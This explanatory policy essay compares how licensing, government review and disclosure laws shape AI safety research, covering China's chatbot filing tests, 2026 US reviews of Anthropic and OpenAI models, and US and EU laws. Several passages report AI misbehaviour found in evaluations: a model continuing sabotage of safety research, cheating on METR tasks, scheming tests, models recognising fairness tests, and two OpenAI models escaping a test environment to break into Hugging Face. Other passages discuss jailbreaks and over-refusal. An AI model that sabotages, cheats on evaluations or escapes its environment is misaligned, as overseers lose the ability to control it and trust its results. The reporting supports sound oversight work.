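A self-driving car can have an excellent crash record and still be dangerous to road workers, because they are a tiny share of the people it passes. Waymo tests its cars on closed courses and then in phases on public roads, but this testing evidently had not solved the problem. California's permits let the DMV act before anyone was hurt, and it could restrict freeway driving without shutting down Waymo's service on city streets. An AI regulator with similar powers might stop a chatbot from giving medical advice without restricting its other functions.

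The restriction also gave Waymo a reason to investigate. It stopped freeway rides in every US market that had them, not just in California, to "evaluate our performance." Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California in 2026, so the first round of fixes had not been enough.

However, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the restriction applies to driverless testing as well as public service, so Waymo will have to show that it has fixed the problem without evidence from ordinary driverless trips on those freeways. This is the difficulty with delay that Gans described.

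### How China reviews chatbots

China's 2023 rules on generative AI come closer to a license for general-purpose models. They require companies to carry out a security assessment and file their models with the authorities if their services could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Officials interpret this to include most public chatbots and image generators.

The rules don't mention a license, and scholars have disagreed about whether filing amounts to one. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, concludes that officials can keep a model off the market. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024. A company submits its own safety report, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials accounts for testing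 the model before launch. If the officials don't like the answers, the company retrains the model and tries again until they are satisfied.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is a national standard that describes the tests companies should run themselves. It lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk. The standard took effect in November 2025 and is formally voluntary, but it supports the filing process.

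| Type of risk | Number of risks | Questions per risk | Questions per risk that the model must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets | 5 | 20 | No minimum |
| Violating other people's rights, including their health and privacy | 7 | 20 | No minimum |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical ones | 2 | 20 | No minimum |

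A company needs at least 2,000 general questions, plus 500 that its model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It updates them every month. To pass, the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 general questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything.

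The 90% pass rate applies to all the general questions together, so a model can pass while doing very badly on a particular harm. Suppose a company writes the minimum of 20 questions about endangering people's health, out of 2,000 in total. A model that gave dangerous answers to all 20 would lose only about one percentage point. It could still meet the written standard, though officials might catch the problem in their own tests. A regulator could easily fix this by setting a separate pass rate for each harm.

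The tests are also weak because they mostly consist of asking the model questions and checking its answers. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise found that a 2024 draft didn't require red-teaming, so a model could pass even if a user could trick it by rewording a question. Companies could hire outsiders to run the tests, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that essentially none did.

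The standard lists among its drafters Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, which also take the tests. Their expertise was probably useful, but they also had a say in how hard their own test would be.

In practice, officials seem to demand more than the standard requires. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that helps others comply, recommended preparing 5,000 to 10,000 general questions when the draft required 2,000, according to Bit Wise. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers were safe, and submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline to answer.

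### Which harms the Chinese tests cover

Political censorship is a large part of this work. According to the same report, about half of the questions that models should refuse concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Officials also run their own tests on political topics and President Xi Jinping (Euronews, 2024). They don't publish their questions, but the insiders who spoke to Bit Wise agreed that the main purpose was to control content.

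The written standard is broader than that. Three of the eight risks it lists under "socialist core values" are direct threats to the state: subversion, damage to national security or China's image, and separatism. The group also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which Western developers also try to keep out of at least some of their models' answers. The standard's ban on false and harmful information could protect the public from dangerous medical claims or the government from embarrassing news.

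The standard requires at least 450 general questions on discrimination, compared with 400 for the whole political group. They test only whether an answer contains discriminatory content. A hiring program could treat Chinese applicants differently by sex or region without writing anything offensive. Detecting this would take paired applications like those Gao and colleagues used, which the standard doesn't require.

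The tests also largely leave out long-term harm. The 31 risks don't include job loss, gradual political persuasion or emotional dependence on a chatbot. If a service is suitable for children, the company must let guardians limit how long children use it, but it doesn't have to study the effects of long use on them. The list also has no separate entries for help with biological weapons or for models that escape human control. A technical document from February 2024 included an instruction to developers to pay attention to such dangers, without explaining how, but the reference was missing from the draft standard that followed.

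Chinese developers have thus tested extensively under a rule that works much like a license, but mostly for the harms that worry their government. We can't attribute all of this testing to the filing system, because China censored the internet long before chatbots, and a company whose chatbot insulted Xi would be in trouble whether or not it had filed.

There is some evidence that official review changed models. NBC Chicago reported that an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company's model failed the first round of tests for unclear reasons and passed only after months of "guessing and adjusting." Developers would probably do better research if regulators explained their refusals. A company that has to guess may block more topics until officials stop objecting, and it may never learn which answers were harmful.

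*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* measured how models respond to 145 politically sensitive prompts. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the prompts, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8%. This gap is consistent with Chinese rules having an effect, but the comparison can't separate the filing requirement from other censorship laws or from the developers' choice of training data. The large differences among the Chinese models suggest that developers had some freedom in how they complied.

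A large market has formed despite review. The number of filed services grew from 64 at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, 2025), 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026), and 1,245 by October 31, 2026 (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). By then, another 955 applications had registered through a simpler process for products that use a model already on file.

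Those totals leave out companies that gave up, because the government publishes only successful filings. They also suggest that reviewers can't examine each service very deeply. Officials accepted 133 new services in September and October 2026, more than two a day. Provincial offices share the work, but nobody could run a trial like Hong and colleagues' eight-week laboratory study for every service.

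Filing has also become faster in some places. In February 2026 Beijing officials said they had cut the average time to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This guidance may spare companies the guessing that the Hangzhou employee described, but they could also learn from it how to pass without becoming any more curious about harms.

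Foreign companies can wait much longer. Apple released its AI features in the United States in October 2024 but did not get approval for them in China until July 2026. Apple would work with the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu to offer the service there (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*), so it seems to have changed its product as well as its schedule. Trade tensions between the two countries may have contributed to the delay. Nothing in the public record indicates that Apple used the time to study harm to Chinese society.

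China's newer rules on AI companions come closer to requiring research after release. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, a company must submit a safety assessment before it launches a human-like service, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. By then the company has records from real users, so officials could ask whether people have become lonelier or dependent on the service. If officials accept another set of test questions instead, the second review will add little to the first. Only one of the 133 services newly filed in September and October 2026 offered human-like interaction, so it will take time to learn which they will do.

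## How have developers behaved under US government review?

Unlike Chinese developers, US developers don't have to file their chatbots with the government, but government testers have examined some of their models since 2024. At first the testers could only give advice. In June 2026, federal officials forced one company's newest models off the market for 18 days and persuaded another to postpone a launch. These events are the closest thing yet to a test of licensing for frontier models.

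### Testing without a veto

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a US Commerce Department center, now called CAISI, test their major models before and after release. Britain had set up a similar body, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the year before. Developers cooperated with both voluntarily, and neither body could stop a release.

US government testers found weaknesses in some models, and the developers fixed them before release. With other models, the testers had little time, got access late or got no access. A developer that denied them access risked some bad publicity but could still release its model.

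Government testers were already concentrating on hacking before officials held back an OpenAI model in June 2026. OpenAI's system card for the previous model, GPT-5.5, has separate sections for evaluations by CAISI and UK AISI. Both evaluations concern cyber capability, a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

### A withheld model and an executive order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for a general release, although no law required the company to restrict it. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations so they could find and fix flaws in important software.

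Hacking causes sudden, traceable harm, so a developer has reason to study it even without a licensing requirement. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep studying it, since it could sell the model much more widely once it had working safeguards.

The announcement also alarmed the government. President Trump planned to sign an order in May on reviewing advanced AI but postponed the signing because he worried the policy could weaken America's lead in technology, according to Newsday. Under the version he signed on June 2, the government asks developers for up to a month of early access to their models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

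In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave officials 60 days to design classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they can choose together with the government. The order bars using these provisions to create a mandatory license.

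On paper, then, the order falls well short of approval regulation, since it neither requires tests nor lets the government refuse a release.

The order's tests also cover only some kinds of misuse. The 2026 International AI Safety Report divides the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks such as mass job displacement, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The order's 30-day limit would also be too short for either of the eight-week trials described earlier, on biology novices and covert persuasion, unless the developer had started them before giving the government access.

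Outsiders are unlikely to notice a bad test, even for hacking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. These centers have staff with security clearances and don't depend on money from AI developers.

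Developers also had some influence on the order. Anthropic reported at the end of June that it had worked closely with officials for ten weeks as they developed their approach.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had filters that were supposed to block dangerous requests about hacking.

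According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its staff, the US government, UK AISI and several private organizations had spent thousands of hours trying to get past these filters. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks many kinds of dangerous help at once. In the month before the launch, Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem.

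On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government didn't publish the directive or its reasons for it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the Commerce Department probably relied on a 2018 law that lets the department privately tell a company that it needs an export license. If so, Anthropic needed a license ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any plan to require one.

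*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of the dispute. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. All eight other models that Anthropic names could write the same demonstration code.

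This research was useful because a jailbreak adds danger only if it gives attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic wanted its product back on the market, and the government has published nothing that could be used to check Anthropic's account.

Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If Anthropic is right that weaker models can do the same things, the filter inconveniences programmers while barely hindering attackers.

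CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested the filters from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The department's own testers thus seem to have thought well of the filters that had led it to impose the ban.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the export controls after Anthropic made security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

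Some of those commitments could lead to more research. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards for those models. It also promised the testers computing power and help from its technical staff. It promised to report serious jailbreaks to officials and let them test the fixes.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker needs to use it and how easily someone could discover it. A regulator would need something like this to decide when a jailbreak justifies blocking a model. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right.

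The ban could also discourage research. If a company may lose its product over a minor weakness that it or its partners find, it faces what Wagner calls a "penalty for knowledge." Anthropic still set up a program for outside researchers to report jailbreaks in Fable 5. One likely reason is that any user might find a jailbreak and publish it, so not looking would not have protected the company. Not looking protects a developer much better when the harm is emotional dependence, because outsiders can't easily study that without the developer's data.

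In its letter to Anthropic, the government didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic at first had to work out what officials wanted, like the company in Hangzhou that had to guess why its model had failed. Anthropic was more successful, partly because it could negotiate with officials directly.

### GPT-5.6 before and after its preview

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on June 26. Instead it offered the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said officials had requested this. It argued that this process shouldn't become the default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend against cyberattacks.

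The government had not yet settled how its reviews would work, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On July 8, officials cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, and OpenAI released it the next day.

OpenAI published one system card with the preview and another with the launch, so readers can compare what it reported before and after the 13-day delay. Both cards describe a monitoring system that reads conversations and blocks dangerous answers. The monitoring percentages in the table are the shares of high-risk examples that this system caught in OpenAI's own tests.

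| What OpenAI reported on safeguards | Preview card, June 26 | Launch card, July 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the best universal jailbreak from its automated search, after fixes | 0% | 0% |
| High-risk biology examples caught | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| High-risk hacking examples caught | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Section on attacks by four private testing organizations | No | Yes |
| Section on attacks by UK AISI | No | Yes |

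Much of the work was complete before the preview began. OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, equivalent to running one powerful chip for about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found initially succeeded on 10% of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The monitoring system's results hardly changed during the preview.

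The outside testing is better evidence that the delay mattered. The four private organizations started testing on June 3 and continued for more than a month, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before the launch. If OpenAI had released the model to everyone on June 26, the testers would have had only 23 days. The delay gave them up to 13 more, although OpenAI doesn't report how many of the weaknesses they found in that time.

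UK AISI's results were more worrying. It tested the safeguards in several rounds, and although OpenAI improved them after each one, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking every time, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Real attackers would probably need longer, because OpenAI had shown the testers its exact policies and the monitoring system's reasoning.

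OpenAI released the model anyway, with the government's approval. A license could have barred release until testers completed a round without finding a universal jailbreak. That rule might keep every frontier model off the market, since Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. A regulator could instead require that jailbreaks take testers at least a certain number of days to find.

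The two cases are hard to reconcile. The government banned Fable 5 over what Anthropic describes as a narrow jailbreak, then cleared GPT-5.6 after UK AISI had repeatedly found universal jailbreaks. Officials may have thought Fable 5 was the more dangerous model, or learned something from the first case. Without a published standard, other developers can't tell which results would lead the government to block a release.

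On this evidence, the reviews changed release dates more clearly than they changed research. They led to a new filter for Fable 5 and gave outsiders more time to attack GPT-5.6, but Anthropic and OpenAI had done most of their reported testing before officials intervened. Some of that earlier testing may have been a response to the government. Anthropic had been talking to officials since April, and any developer could have guessed that officials would object to a model with weak safeguards. The published dates can't show how much of this testing the companies did in anticipation of a review.

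### Hacking and other harms

The GPT-5.6 safeguards that changed most were those against hacking, the risk the government was examining. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that they block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as the safeguards for previous models. In tests based on real use, 98.1% of answers about hacking from Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, were safe, up from 92.8% for GPT-5.5.

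On the most severe biology requests, however, the share of safe answers fell from 95.8% to 94.3%, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. The model also became much less likely to refuse harmless biology questions. These tests cover the model without the monitoring system, which should catch many of its mistakes.

Economic theory predicts this pattern when a regulator checks one harm more closely than others. But there are other explanations. GPT-5.6 is better at hacking than its predecessor, so it needed stronger safeguards, and biologists may have complained about unnecessary refusals.

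OpenAI also let outsiders study dangers that the order doesn't mention. UK AISI tested whether the model would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed cases when the model started from scratch. When researchers placed the model partway through an act of sabotage, it actively continued about 1% of the time. The research group METR tried to measure how long a task the model could complete by itself, but the model cheated so often that METR didn't consider the result robust. Apollo Research tested the model for strategic deception and didn't find a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in earlier models.

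These studies are some of the best evidence that developers will voluntarily let outsiders look for harms. They mostly concern catastrophes, which the companies already treat as grounds for extra safeguards. For example, OpenAI's framework for severe risks rates models on their capabilities in hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and improving AI itself.

OpenAI has developed a promising way to forecast how often a model will cause some everyday harms after release. OpenAI takes past GPT-5.5 conversations from users who allow this, deletes the last answer and has GPT-5.6 write a new one. A program checks the new answers for violations of OpenAI's rules. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI predicted that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and that unacceptable answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the typical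 forecast was off by a factor of about 1.2.

A regulator could require such forecasts without burdening the developer much, and they would reveal some of the rare short-term harms that small trials miss. But the method replaces only one answer in a past conversation, so it can't show whether a year of talking to the new model would make someone lonelier or change how they vote. The June order didn't prompt this work, since OpenAI had already published experimental forecasts for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

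The public record of the US government's own testing has also become less complete in one respect. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI listed CAISI's evaluation of hacking ability alongside those of Irregular, a security company, and UK AISI. The corresponding part of the launch card for GPT-5.6 includes results from Irregular and UK AISI but none from CAISI.

Those results help explain the government's concern. In UK AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company's network, GPT-5.6 succeeded in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. UK AISI judged that GPT-5.6 could attack at least small company networks with weak security, once it had access to them. CAISI may have reached similar conclusions and kept them confidential, but readers can't tell from the card whether it did.

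### The unpublished framework

In *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2026), described the June reviews as essentially a licensing regime that officials denied running, with rules they seemed to be inventing as they went. He also cited a Financial Times report that the government was working on voluntary cybersecurity standards. A developer that met them could reasonably expect officials not to object to a release.

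In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework Trump had ordered, but it didn't publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which AI policy advocates wrote to Trump on September 9, asks him to release the framework.

Critics on the left and right agree that the process now works like a license. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the ban on Fable 5 implicitly threatens every other developer, so cooperation is voluntary in name only. The libertarian Cato Institute calls the process a "licensing system in disguise." Cato opposes FDA-style review of AI, but points out that the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. Both think tanks want Congress to set limits, partly because they fear a president could use the process against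 political opponents.

Officials could publish the kinds of harm they test for and the results that would block a release, while keeping the exact questions in the government's hacking tests secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train their models to do well on them without making the models safer. But a developer that doesn't know which harms are tested or which results would block a release can't plan a study around the standard. It may do better by building good relations with officials, for example by offering them staff and computing power.

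The secrecy also makes it impossible to tell whether the framework covers anything beyond hacking. The order that led to the framework did not call for broader coverage.

### The September accord and its auditors

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) announced an accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence." Trump also issued another executive order that day, and the vice president stressed that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

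Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The White House was considering whether to turn it into binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31 to monitor their models' safety. By the same date, they are to announce plans for technical controls that "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They promised to have minimum internal standards for these controls by January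 31, 2027. They also aim to have an independent committee of each board meet by then to review compliance.

These promises extend the government's attention beyond people who use AI for hacking to models that break into systems on their own. If the auditors can examine models while companies are still using them internally, they might find problems that a short test before release would miss. The auditors have no evident reason to look at discrimination, persuasion or effects on jobs.

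The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due. The companies will write those standards themselves, so a company could set a standard it already meets, and its auditor could then truthfully confirm that it complies.

In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) reports that the agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the dated commitments Stan lists requires the companies to publish the auditors' findings or to delay a model because of them.

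## Do disclosure laws and voluntary promises produce the same research?

A license adds little if developers would do the same research without one, either because they have promised to or because a law makes them publish what they find. AI companies began making public promises about safety research in 2023. California has required the largest developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The European Union asks for more than these states, but it also lets companies release most AI products without approval.

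### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models for societal risks and for whether they could help people with weapons and hacking. They also promised to prioritize research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy.

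In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest (83%) and Apple lowest (13%). Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming for every kind of risk on the list. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces.

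Companies may have done research they didn't publish, so the scores could be too low. The scores could also be too high, because any constructive step earned the point. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with the child-safety group Thorn, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The four questions about research on societal risks covered safety research, privacy, children and trust-and-safety teams. None was specifically about bias or discrimination, so a company could get full marks on them without studying either.

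It is also unclear whether the promises changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fit the commitments better. If so, the White House mostly got a written record of what those companies were doing anyway. The White House also set up no way to check whether the companies kept their promises.

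A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. Anthropic's safety framework once committed it to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't offer enough assurance about the risks. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticized the company for abandoning that commitment in the framework's third version. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

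### Missing and late system cards

The 2023 commitments included public reports on safety tests, but companies have sometimes released models without such reports. Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI, which had not signed the commitments, launched Grok 4 that July and published a card about six weeks later. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders couldn't see the results during those weeks.

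The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had also cut the time it gives testers to examine new models from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can speed up a test made of thousands of questions but not a four-week trial of emotional dependence.

A late card doesn't prove that a company did its research late. But each of these companies decided for itself which releases needed a report and when to publish it.

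### What the state laws require

California's first attempt at a law, SB 1047, would have required safety tests and yearly outside audits of the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows that approach.

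Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report by the time it makes a new frontier model available to anyone else, so it can no longer postpone the report by calling a release experimental. The report must describe the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also report their assessments of catastrophic risks and the results, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A developer is large if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank.

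But the law sets no standard for the research. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers only have to describe whether and how they assess, reduce and manage catastrophic risks. The final law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

That definition excludes most of the societal harms that a license might lead developers to study. Discrimination in hiring, lost jobs and a gradual change in voters' opinions don't happen in a single incident. A chatbot that triggered mental health crises in 10,000 people, one at a time, wouldn't meet the definition either. California has a separate law on companion chatbots, but SB 53 itself gives developers no reason to investigate any of these harms.

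New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, also reflected in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. For the newer laws, the table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

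| Law | In effect | Main duties of large developers | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents | Every year from 2028 |

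Illinois's audits are the biggest step toward checking companies' claims. The audits will probably make it harder for a company to claim it ran tests that it didn't. They are less likely to broaden its research, because the required frameworks cover only catastrophes.

California is moving slowly in the same direction. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new laws. One lets the state approve auditors whom developers may choose to hire, and the other requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to have an audit. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on making independent checks compulsory.

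Because developers write their own frameworks, they can promise less once the law holds them to their promises. Calvin complained that Anthropic had created a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, and that this framework had no binding rules about how Anthropic uses models internally. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended this as a matter of flexibility and said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed.

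The law also didn't cover a serious incident of the type it was meant to address. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. State officials said the break-in didn't meet the law's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), but OpenAI disclosed it anyway.

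The Carnegie Endowment reviewed SB 53's first year in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). It regards the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, since companies have most of the expertise and governments risk locking in bad rules if they act too early. It calls the law a critical first step, but wants California to expand its capacity for outside evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The review comes partly from people who developed the approach, as one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also helped lead the expert report behind the law and has since joined Anthropic.

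*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, takes a similar view, calling compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against licensing, because a regulator could update its tests without new legislation.

### Europe's two sets of rules

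The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for products built for sensitive uses. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so it is much broader than California's definition of a catastrophe.

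A Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. It lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers large-scale attempts to distort people's beliefs or behavior, so Europe already requires some of the research on persuasion that the American laws leave out. Signatories must also consider whether a model poses other systemic risks. This could lead them to study discrimination or emotional dependence, but the developer first judges which risks count.

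Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on their assessment of each new model, but they can release the model without the office's approval. Since August 2, 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Act has more force than the state laws because a developer that skips its risk assessment could lose its European customers.

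It isn't clear how much the AI Office can use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On August 24 the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, takes the requests as a sign that the office expects companies to have their documents ready. Although the requests test whether companies did the paperwork, the answers may also show whether they did the research.

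Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. He wants the office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

The Act's rules for high-risk products, such as programs that screen job applicants, would require research on discrimination. Before selling such a product, a company will have to examine its training data for bias, test its accuracy and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. But for most of these products, including hiring programs, the company makes that last assessment itself. The ones that need an outside assessor are mainly certain biometric systems and products, such as many medical devices, that already needed one under other laws.

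Vohra and Ravikiran found that models often recognize standard fairness tests, so a company that evaluates its own models could pass such a test honestly and still learn very little from it.

The EU has also postponed these rules to December 2027 for stand-alone products and August 2028 for AI built into other regulated products. National regulators will do much of the enforcement. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact.

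### What METR found at Anthropic

Developers also invite outsiders to review their research. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). METR has since reviewed Anthropic's work several times, but had no power to hold back a model.

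In August, Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the part about models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

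Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, so people who read only that version could not have discovered it.

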